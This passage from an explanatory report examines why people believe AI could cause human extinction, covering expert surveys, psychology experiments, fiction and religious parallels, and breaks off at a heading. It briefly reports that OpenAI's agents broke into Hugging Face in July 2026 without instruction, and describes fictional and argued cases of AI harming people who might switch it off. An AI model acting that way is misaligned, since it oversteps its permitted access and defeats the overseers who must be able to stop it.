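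Katja Grace, who leads the survey, thinks people's opinions had little effect on whether they responded. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest when extinction came up. In *FAQ*, Grace also mentions a tiny informal poll of people who had not responded, in which roughly a tenth said their opinions were the reason, though she doubts the true share is that high.

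In the survey behind the 2024 result, about 90% of the people invited did not respond, so the boycotters would make up 9% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered below 10%, and the other non-respondents think like those who replied, the share giving 10% or more would drop from 51% to about 46%. The median would fall below 10% but stay well above zero. It would be near zero only if non-respondents in general were far more sceptical than those who replied, and Grace has some evidence against this. In 2023 she looked only at people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who therefore had no obvious reason to answer out of concern. Their median was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

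The University College London survey is more vulnerable to this kind of bias because, according to Grace, only 4% of the researchers who were contacted replied.

### Does knowing the arguments raise the estimate?

Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. The arguments may be good and convince people who work through them, or people who are already worried may read more about the subject. Researchers can't separate these explanations with a one-time survey. The Harvard event is more informative because estimates rose most among people new to the arguments, but they had just heard one of the best-known advocates of the case speak.

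Many experts have apparently never encountered the arguments for existential risk from AI in detail. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts. According to Intelligibberish, an anonymous site, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Intelligibberish concludes that most researchers are calm because they have not studied the question.

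Unfamiliarity with the argument may not fully explain the low estimates. A person can know an idea without knowing its name, and someone who has built AI systems for twenty years may have good reasons to doubt a theory about them without having read it. Still, if four in five experts have not encountered one of the argument's main steps, their low estimates are not a considered rejection of it. The high estimates from the summit have the opposite weakness, because they come from people who knew the argument well and were mostly convinced by it before they were asked.

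### What individuals said in autumn 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned, several well-known researchers gave their own estimates. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at roughly 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* adds that Palisade admits its sample is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were most likely to agree to an interview.

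Some of these figures depend on conditions that people easily leave out when repeating them. Klainerman notes that Irving gave no time horizon for his 50%. He also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years, but only without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to step in could accept Williams's figure and still be fairly hopeful.

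Even the time limit can change when an estimate is reported. Evan Hubinger gave his "more than 10%" for the next ten years. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports it that way, but the summary at the top of the same page uses "this decade", which leaves about four years.

Other prominent people gave no numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His statement is about loss of control, not extinction. Nate Soares told Scripps News that he thinks the most likely outcome is that every human being dies (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

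In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says a suggested one-in-ten risk that AI wipes out humanity over the next ten years "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also says, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

The number 10% turns up suspiciously often. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative also gave a 10% chance, but to a far smaller disaster.

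| Who said about 10% | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 (median) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts (median) | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, if progress is rapid | 2100 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative experts | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, without new safeguards | Five years |
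| Hinton | AI kills everyone | Ten years |
| Nanda ("at least") | Extinction | Not given |

Killing everyone means killing about 8,000 times as many people as the million in the MIT question, and the deadlines range from five years to none at all. The figures come from different groups, so they need not be consistent. But if all five were careful estimates, it would be quite a coincidence that they match. It seems likelier that many people say 10% when they think something is improbable but much too likely to ignore.

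Language models give estimates similar to those in the earlier surveys. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, five times each. The models learned from text that includes reports of the earlier surveys, so they are probably repeating those results. People read the same reports, which may influence their estimates too.

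### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, objected in September 2026 that such forecasts rest on no special knowledge and no model. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the many past fires, and an engineer can estimate the chance that a bridge will fail from a tested theory of how steel behaves under load. Nobody has comparable data or a comparable theory for extinction by AI.

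The insurer's figure is a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases. Humanity has never gone extinct, and nobody would be here to record it if it had. Using a broader class of events does not help much, because the rate depends on which class one picks. It is zero if advanced AI is classed with new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, but much higher if AI is classed with the arrival of more capable competitors, since many species have died out after humans reached them. The two sides disagree mostly about which comparison to use. Cappelen and colleagues, with their four safeguards, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in his estimate, split the question into steps, but they still have to guess the probability of each step.

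How a question is asked also has a large effect on the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave estimates almost a million times lower. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less affected, but their answers also vary with the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists this sensitivity among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. In December 2024, AI Impacts respondents expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, they said 2098, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

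Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related complaint to Scripps News, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong, and that otherwise they resemble religious arguments. If humanity survives to 2036, that will not prove Hinton's 10% estimate wrong, because he gave survival a 90% chance.

Grace concedes much of this. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and treats them as rough estimates. Her best reply is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that regulates AI and one that leaves it alone are both acting on a guess about how dangerous it is, and she would rather have the open guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge. She adds that people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction,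 which the surveys refute even if every number in them is badly off.

This reply is a better reason to ask the question than to rely on the answer. Averaging many guesses cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that everyone shares, and researchers who read the same papers, watch the same products and know the same famous number probably share several. The objection also applies to reassuring figures. Someone who says the risk is below one in a thousand has no base rate or tested model either, and is making a much more confident claim. Without good evidence, it is reasonable to give a wide range of possible values rather than a low one.

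The Forecasting Research Institute offers a partial answer to Khlaaf. A Bloomberg article, available in Greek as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, calls the institute's panel the best attempt its writers know of, because it collects specific predictions and then checks their accuracy. For instance, the panel has predicted how much Americans will report losing to cybercrime in 2026, 2028 and 2031, which anyone will be able to check against the FBI's figures. In time this should show which forecasters understand where AI is going. It will be weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can predict next year's fraud losses very well without knowing what a superintelligence would do.

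## Psychological sources of the fear

Psychologists have found several things that make people uneasy about machines, including signs that a machine can feel or can ignore orders. Most of their experiments used robots, though, and few dealt with extinction. Psychologists have also described habits of mind that would lead people to underrate such a danger.

### Machines that seem to feel

Many people find a robot with an almost human face creepier than one that is plainly a machine. The roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until at some point liking suddenly drops. He called this drop the uncanny valley. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that a humanlike face is unnerving because it makes people see a mind behind it. They distinguished two mental capacities: agency, the ability to plan and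 exercise self-control, and experience, the ability to feel things such as pain and fear.

Researchers recruited 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed each 12 seconds of video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its lifelike face, while others saw it from behind, with only the wiring and electrical parts visible. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), average unease was 1.77 among those who saw the face and 1.32 among the rest. People who saw the face also thought Kaspar more capable of feeling, but no more capable of planning.

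Because a face changes many things at once, the next experiment didn't use one. Forty-five people read about an imaginary supercomputer. Some read that it was an ordinary but very powerful computer, others that it could plan and act independently, and the rest that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. In a third experiment, 44 people read about a man who was either normal, unable to plan, or unable to feel.

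| Description | Average unease (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Computer, ordinary but powerful | 1.22 |
| Computer that can plan | 1.36 |
| Computer that can feel | 3.27 |
| Normal man | 1.88 |
| Man who cannot plan | 1.98 |
| Man who cannot feel | 2.88 |

Gray and Wegner concluded that people become uneasy when they sense feeling where they do not expect it, or fail to sense it where they expect it. They also mentioned that monkeys show a version of the uncanny valley, so ideas about minds are probably not the whole explanation.

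The argument that AI will destroy humanity is about machines that plan, and it works just as well if they feel nothing. Yet the computer that could plan hardly bothered anyone, so the experiment doesn't easily explain the fear of extinction. Only about 15 people read each description, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and there does seem to be one. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with descriptions of a new generation of robots. People found robots that could feel the eeriest, but they also found robots that could plan eerier than robots that were mere tools.

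A person can also find something eerie, such as a doll, without expecting it to do harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human motives, feelings or character to things that may lack them. It suggests that describing AI in human terms may make imagined future minds more vivid and so encourage fears about them, but adds that researchers have yet to establish whether it does.

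### Machines that can ignore orders

A robot might also seem threatening because of what it could take from people. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) distinguished "realistic" threats, to jobs, resources and safety, from threats to identity, meaning people's sense that humans are distinctive. They showed American participants a video of robots doing various tasks. They told one group that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the other that the robots could only follow commands.

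People who thought the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as more threatening in both ways, had a more negative attitude to them, and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to account statistically for this opposition, but realistic threats often accounted for more of it. Hurt pride about no longer being special therefore seems to matter, though usually less than worry about jobs, resources and safety. The researchers varied the robots' autonomy but not the sense of threat, so some people may have come to dislike the robots first and felt threatened as a result.

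The participants' reaction was not obviously irrational, because a machine that can disregard commands is harder to stop. But the experiment combined the ability to act alone with the ability to disobey, and a machine can have the first without the second. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, works on its own but stops when its owner presses the button. A study that separated the two abilities could help show whether people object to machines acting alone or only to machines that might disobey.

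Someone who fears unemployment and someone who fears being killed could both score high on realistic threat, so the result cannot show how many participants feared for their lives, let alone for humanity. Even the word "existential" does not reliably refer to human extinction in this research. *Suspicious of AI?*, which found that perceived autonomy predicts belief in conspiracies involving AI, adapted its questions from an "Existential Threat Scale". One asks whether AI makes people worry that something bad is going to happen to society, and a person who expects a wave of fraud could truthfully answer "very much".

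### Dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control

The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how dreadful they seem and how much control people have over their own exposure. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* describes how researchers use this approach, the psychometric paradigm, to explain why people perceive some hazards differently from others. The ratings usually form two clusters: dread, which includes whether a hazard is fatal and whether it could be catastrophic, and the unknown, which includes whether the public and scientists understand it.

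Extinction by AI should score close to the maximum on both. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) uses a national Pew Research Center survey to sort Americans by how they see the risks of AI. It describes AI as a typical example of a hazard that is new and that people feel unable to control, but this is its starting theory, and the paper studies how views of AI relate to worries about road safety.

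Perceptions of risk do not always fall into the two clusters. *Public health crisis as a stress test* examined how Americans perceived COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For two of these four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third cluster separate from dread. People's sense of control over AI may therefore need to be studied separately from their dread of it, since someone could dread a superintelligence and still trust engineers to contain it.

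Slovic also found that people who consider a technology risky tend to see less benefit in it, and vice versa (*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Dolan (2025) reports in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* that people's overall judgement of AI depends more on how useful they find it than on their fears about its safety. YouGov found in April 2023 that frequent users of AI were more concerned about it ending humanity than people who never used it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if belief in extinction followed this pattern. A theory that explains attitudes to AI in general may not explain beliefs about extinction.

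### Anxious people

Some of the fear may have more to do with the person than with AI. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a study in which people who were less neurotic, less lonely, more agreeable or more familiar with technology tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favourably. These are correlations, and people can view AI's impact unfavourably without expecting it to cause extinction.

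Other people expect the world to end soon, with or without AI. According to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), a third of the people social psychologists surveyed in the United States feel it will happen in their lifetimes. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* adds that those who felt the end was near rated global threats as more severe and supported extreme measures against them. For them, AI may be only the latest possible cause, which would help explain why so many of YouGov's respondents called several causes of extinction likely. A specific fear could also produce the general expectation, because anyone convinced that a particular threat will soon kill everyone has to believe that the end is near.

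Researchers who study "AI anxiety" mostly measure something other than the fear that AI will destroy humanity. *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI* lists its usual components as anxiety about learning to use AI, fear of losing one's job, unease at how opaque and unpredictable the systems are, and "sociotechnical blindness", which covers misconceptions about how autonomous AI systems are, including the belief that they may operate without human oversight. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, reports a similar argument by Johnson and Verdicchio that the anxiety is sustained by a picture of autonomous machines that leaves out the people involved.

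Extinction is not among the four components, so a high score cannot show that someone expects it. Counting belief in unsupervised AI as a misconception also assumes an answer to one of the questions in dispute. "Misconception" may be a fair description of what someone believes if they think a chatbot has secret plans, but it is a poor one if they have read that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to.

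### What headlines about extinction do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did ask about existential risk. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality.

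People who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings were higher than the control group's by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31 points. That difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

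After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi noticed a flaw in the capability question. Participants had rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, but a person can think AI capable of ending humanity without expecting it to. In the later experiments, they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years. The increases of 0.28 and 0.25 are for the capability question, so they do not show that the headlines convinced people that extinction was coming.

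Hoes and Gilardi also tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, as Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie fear, and found no consistent sign that it does. In their second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction. The drop did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people. People thought immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

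Institutions could still be distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes this point, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. A newspaper reader can worry about misinformation and extinction at once, but a ministry with twenty AI specialists has to decide what they work on.

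Reading five headlines is also limited exposure. At the much longer Harvard event in March 2026, Kestin and Soares found that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, although the mean rose by only about six points. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports an online panic that September, when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. A warning from someone who has just resigned from an AI company is probably more persuasive than an anonymous headline in a survey, so the 2024 experiments may understate the effect of such warnings.

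### How much of the fear this explains

Nobody yet knows what share of the belief in extinction comes from any of these causes. An experiment can show that a cause produces fear without showing how much of the public's fear comes from it. In Gray and Wegner's second experiment, the description of the computer accounted for 83% of the variation in unease, but only because little else differed between the participants' situations. In the wider population, the share would depend on how many people think AI can feel, and on everything else that frightens them.

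Fear of robots or unemployment also cannot be treated as belief in extinction. Hoes and Gilardi analysed which answers went together and found that existential and immediate risks formed two separate groups. Many people worry a great deal about their jobs without expecting humanity to die out, and the reverse is possible too. Participants in the robot experiments were not asked about extinction, so the results can at most suggest possible sources of that fear.

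These findings are even less informative about specialists. Most of Gray and Wegner's participants were young people who had just seen a short video or read a few lines about an imaginary computer. Evan Hubinger, who works with advanced AI systems every day, may be wrong about them, but he is unlikely to fear them because of a robot's face.

### Biases that push the other way

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no examples to recall. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites an argument that this leads people to neglect new kinds of risk and the very largest disasters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, discussed this and other biases in a 2008 book chapter on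 how people judge global risks. With AI, however, the heuristic could also lead people to overestimate the danger, because films have given them many vivid fictional examples.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, name two more obstacles, an unwillingness to think about death and a tendency to underestimate exponential growth. If some ability of AI systems doubled every four months, it would double nine times in three years and become 512 times as great. Someone who expected every four months to bring the same amount of progress as the first four would predict only a tenfold increase. This is an error only if the doubling continues, which many sceptics doubt. The paper, written by people who work on campaigns about AI, argued in November 2025 that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public action.

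In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort sceptics' objections by the type of mistaken thinking behind them. They are right that a sudden leap in AI's abilities is no less plausible for being hard to imagine. But they did not test any sceptics, and some of the objections they list, such as the lack of a clear path from present methods to general intelligence, are arguments rather than failures of imagination.

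Other biases have more effect on how much people care about extinction than on how likely they think it is. Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, asking people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% to 100%, with different groups answering different versions of the question. Parfit thought the second was far worse, because it also destroys everything humanity might have become.

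| Version of the question | British participants who found the step to extinction worse | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| No further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

People seem to focus on the victims and forget about the future unless someone mentions it. But among 28 people who considered preventing extinction and similar disasters the most important cause, 86% judged the final step, from near-extinction to extinction, to be worse without being reminded of the future.

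Anyone who simply counts deaths should choose the first step, which kills four times as many people as the second, so this is not quite insensitivity to the number of victims. Such a person disagrees with Parfit about what makes extinction bad, which is not clearly a mistake. Hoes and Gilardi provide better evidence of insensitivity. Their participants thought existential risks, if they happened, would have about the same impact as immediate harms.

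Commentators often dismiss rare disasters in favour of current problems. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, cites a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Even a small chance of a big enough disaster can deserve attention, and the experiments with headlines give little reason to think that readers can worry about only one thing at a time.

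Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China how likely human extinction is this century, from any cause and not just AI. They also asked how likely it would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median American estimate was 5%, but the median threshold was 30%. In China the medians were 15% and 40%.

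The researchers then tried to make 1,000 Americans think about the number of victims. Half of the experiment's design was a control condition, in which people simply said how likely extinction would have to be. In the other condition they first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. If only the expected number of deaths mattered, the threshold should be far lower. Somebody who would give top priority to a 10% risk to the city should do the same for humanity at

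10% × 1 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0012%.

Even with the lower threshold, people's priorities hardly changed. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise issues such as healthcare and education) to +3 (strongly prioritise preventing extinction), the average was 0.54 in the control condition and 0.64 among those who had thought about the city, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In another experiment, some of the 568 participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Coleman and colleagues expected this to make extinction a higher priority, since the training stressed that unlikely disasters can matter if the stakes are large enough. It had no effect on priorities, but the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% among people who had taken the training and 12% among those who had not.

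## Cultural sources of the fear

Writers were imagining machines taking over from humanity about a century before 1965, when I. J. Good described a machine that could design its own successors. Most people who hear a warning about AI today have already come across the idea in a book or a film, which may make the warning easier to believe. But the machines' motives vary widely from story to story, and few of them resemble anything in researchers' warnings about AI.

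### Five stories and their motives

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist builds a living creature and abandons it in disgust. The creature starts out gentle and turns to murder, in revenge, only after people have repeatedly rejected it. It promises to leave humanity alone if Frankenstein makes it a female companion. He begins the work but destroys her, partly because he fears the pair would have children, a "race of devils" that would threaten the human species.

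In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were evolving as animals do, with their human users doing the work of natural selection, and that people were creating their own successors. These machines would have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice". They would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and treat them kindly, because they would need humans to build and repair them. Butler was therefore describing a future in which humans lose power rather than die out, though he saw that machines would stop depending on people if they could reproduce by themselves. The letter is partly a joke (he regrets that courtship between steam engines seems a long way off), but it ends by demanding the destruction of every machine.

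Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory makes artificial workers of flesh and blood. Before the robots revolt, people have already stopped having children because nobody needs human labour. Universities ask for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more robot soldiers, and no one dares to demand a complete stop. Helena, the director's wife, persuades a scientist to make some of the robots more human, hoping they will understand people and not hate them. Instead, these robots want to be masters, and they order robots everywhere to kill all of mankind. Their leader later tells the last man alive to read history, and explains that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human.

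Čapek also includes a less psychological explanation for the revolt. The factory's business manager points out that the scientist altered only a few hundred robots, about one in a million. He blames the sheer number of robots, which he attributes to demand. The robots spare one builder because he works with his hands as they do. They are dying out too, because Helena has burned the only instructions for making new ones. Then two of them fall in love, and the builder calls them Adam and Eve. In the terms used for AI today, the play moves from human extinction, or near extinction, to a kind of succession.

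Isaac Asimov thought such stories had made people afraid of the wrong thing. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster*, he introduced the term "Frankenstein complex" in his 1947 story *Little Lost Robot* for the fear that mechanical beings will punish people for presuming to create them. Robohub's *The original I, Robot had a Frankenstein complex* distinguishes it from the uncanny valley, because the complex is a belief that intelligent robots will rebel whatever they look like. Asimov saw a robot as one more tool, which engineers could make safe as toolmakers put handles on knives. His robots must follow three laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people. In *Little Lost Robot*, however, engineers have weakened that law in a few robots. When an irritated man tells one of these to get lost, it takes the order literally and hides among identical machines.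 The order and a growing sense of its own superiority eventually lead it to attack a scientist to avoid being found.

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), the American military puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its defences. Skynet comes to see all people, not just the enemy, as a threat and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. Some survive and fight back, so the film depicts a catastrophe short of extinction.

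Asimov's disobedient robot and Skynet come closest to the modern argument, in which a system harms people because they get in the way of its task or might switch it off. A reader who knew only Shelley and Čapek would expect machines that hate us. In both works, and in Butler's letter, it also matters a great deal whether the creations can reproduce without human help. Many researchers now have a similar worry about AI systems that build better AI systems.

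In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) concludes that fiction fundamentally shapes our expectations of AI, partly because people credit the writers Stanisław Lem and Isaac Asimov with the idea of a "singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word, was also a novelist, but he taught mathematics as well, and I. J. Good was a statistician. Even if novelists thought of the singularity first, they may not be the reason scientists later came to believe in it.

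### Four hopes and their matching fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identifies four hopes for AI, each paired with a fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their identity as they become more machine than human. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope AI will fulfil their desires, but fear that humans will then no longer need each other. They hope AI will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn against them. Whether a hope becomes its matching fear depends on who is in control.

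In a lecture summary, Dihal explains that the hopes are unstable because the humanlike qualities a machine would need to fulfil them would also allow it to refuse. A weapon that can recognise an enemy and decide when to fire is useful to a general partly because it doesn't wait for orders, which also makes it dangerous.

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed a representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about all eight ideas. Those who had heard of AI rated each idea from 1 to 10 for how concerned or excited it made them and for how likely they thought it was. The table counts only strong answers, meaning the three lowest or three highest scores.

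| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Make us prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
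| Strengthen our military power | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

The last row represents the fear of an uprising, but its wording mentions neither rebellion nor killing. Someone could agree that computers will become more powerful than humans and expect the result to be pleasant, so the 30% who thought this likely did not necessarily expect extinction. Concern about redundancy was slightly higher. Jobs were still the main worry seven years later, when Euronews (2026) reported a King's College London survey in which the British public viewed AI with more fear than excitement.

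The evidence that people got their fears from films is thin. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, probably in part because of films and television. But only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. Tabloid newspapers often illustrate stories about AI with that film's robot, yet people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than us (39%, against 47% of the rest), which surprised the researchers. These results don't rule out an influence, because people forget where they picked up an idea and the researchers didn't ask them. Finding out would take a study of where individuals first met the idea, which the paper recommends.

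### Religion and the end of the world

The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci argued in 2008 that futurist writing about AI repeats the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. The apocalyptic writers felt alienated from a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, in which the faithful would live in purified bodies. Geraci compared them with the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who see the human body as a limitation, expect machines to surpass us within decades, and look forward to people moving their minds into computers. Moravec imagines intelligence then spreading through space as a "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil writes of the universe waking up.

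Geraci wrote about optimists, but Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends the comparison to people who expect AI to kill everyone. Thelot describes six stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, an intervention that saves it, and a utopia. In the AI version, job losses are the suffering, superintelligence is the threat, and the researchers who solve alignment are the saviours.

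Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, probably the best-known pessimists, are a good test because they share some of the optimists' hopes. *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile essay in Truthdig, quotes Yudkowsky on a "glorious transhumanist future". It also quotes a report in which their institute said it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human systems.

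| Feature | Apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete break with the past, and soon | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone builds superintelligence |
| A perfected world afterwards | Certain | Expected | Possible, but only if people learn to control AI first |
| New bodies | Resurrection | Minds moved into machines | A hope for the distant future |
| Who survives the disaster | The faithful | No disaster on this scale | Nobody |
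| Can people prevent it? | No, God has decided | They would not want to | Yes, by not building it |

The last two rows are serious mismatches. A biblical apocalypse is good news for believers, because it rewards them and punishes their enemies. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares fear, a superintelligence kills everyone, including those who warned about it. Thelot describes the cataclysm in both kinds of story as inevitable and necessary for paradise to arrive, but Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent it and insist that humanity could still decide not to build the machine. Thelot's six stages also combine ideas from different groups, since the prophecy of freedom from our bodies comes from the optimists and the threat to survival from the pessimists.

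The six stages are so general that they fit many real dangers. One of Thelot's own examples is an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. If astronomers discovered such an asteroid tomorrow, their announcement would count as a prophecy and the people who deflected it as saviours, but it would be a mistake to ignore the warning for that reason. Thelot therefore goes too far in concluding that the resemblance makes warnings about AI less relevant to policy. The resemblance may help explain why some people find the story of AI doom so gripping, and why a promised utopia so often comes with it. An estimate like Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" fits the pattern less well, because prophets do not usually present their predictions as unlikely to come true.

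### East and West

Commentators often say that the West fears robots while Japan loves them. They usually attribute Japan's affection to Shinto, in which objects can have spirits, and to friendly fictional robots such as Astro Boy. Cave and colleagues mention earlier evidence that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about having AI as a friend. They also warn against applying their British results to the rest of the world.

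The contrast is weaker when researchers ask people in several countries the same questions. In a 2007 study, the roboticist Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people in seven countries about negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the most positive, the Mexicans were the most negative, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. Many participants belonged to online communities for owners of a robot dog, so the study is a poor guide to whole populations. In larger surveys by the polling company Ipsos, far fewer people in Japan than in Britain or the United States say AI products make them nervous. But attitudes also vary within East Asia, since the Japanese are much less excited about such products than South Koreans are.

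Being comfortable with robots also does not mean believing that humanity is safe. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median Chinese estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was three times the American one. The question covered extinction from any cause, but the result does not support the idea that fear of extinction is distinctively Western. To test that idea properly, researchers would need to ask representative samples in China, Japan, South Korea and several Western countries the same question about extinction caused by AI.

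### Do AI companies spread the story?

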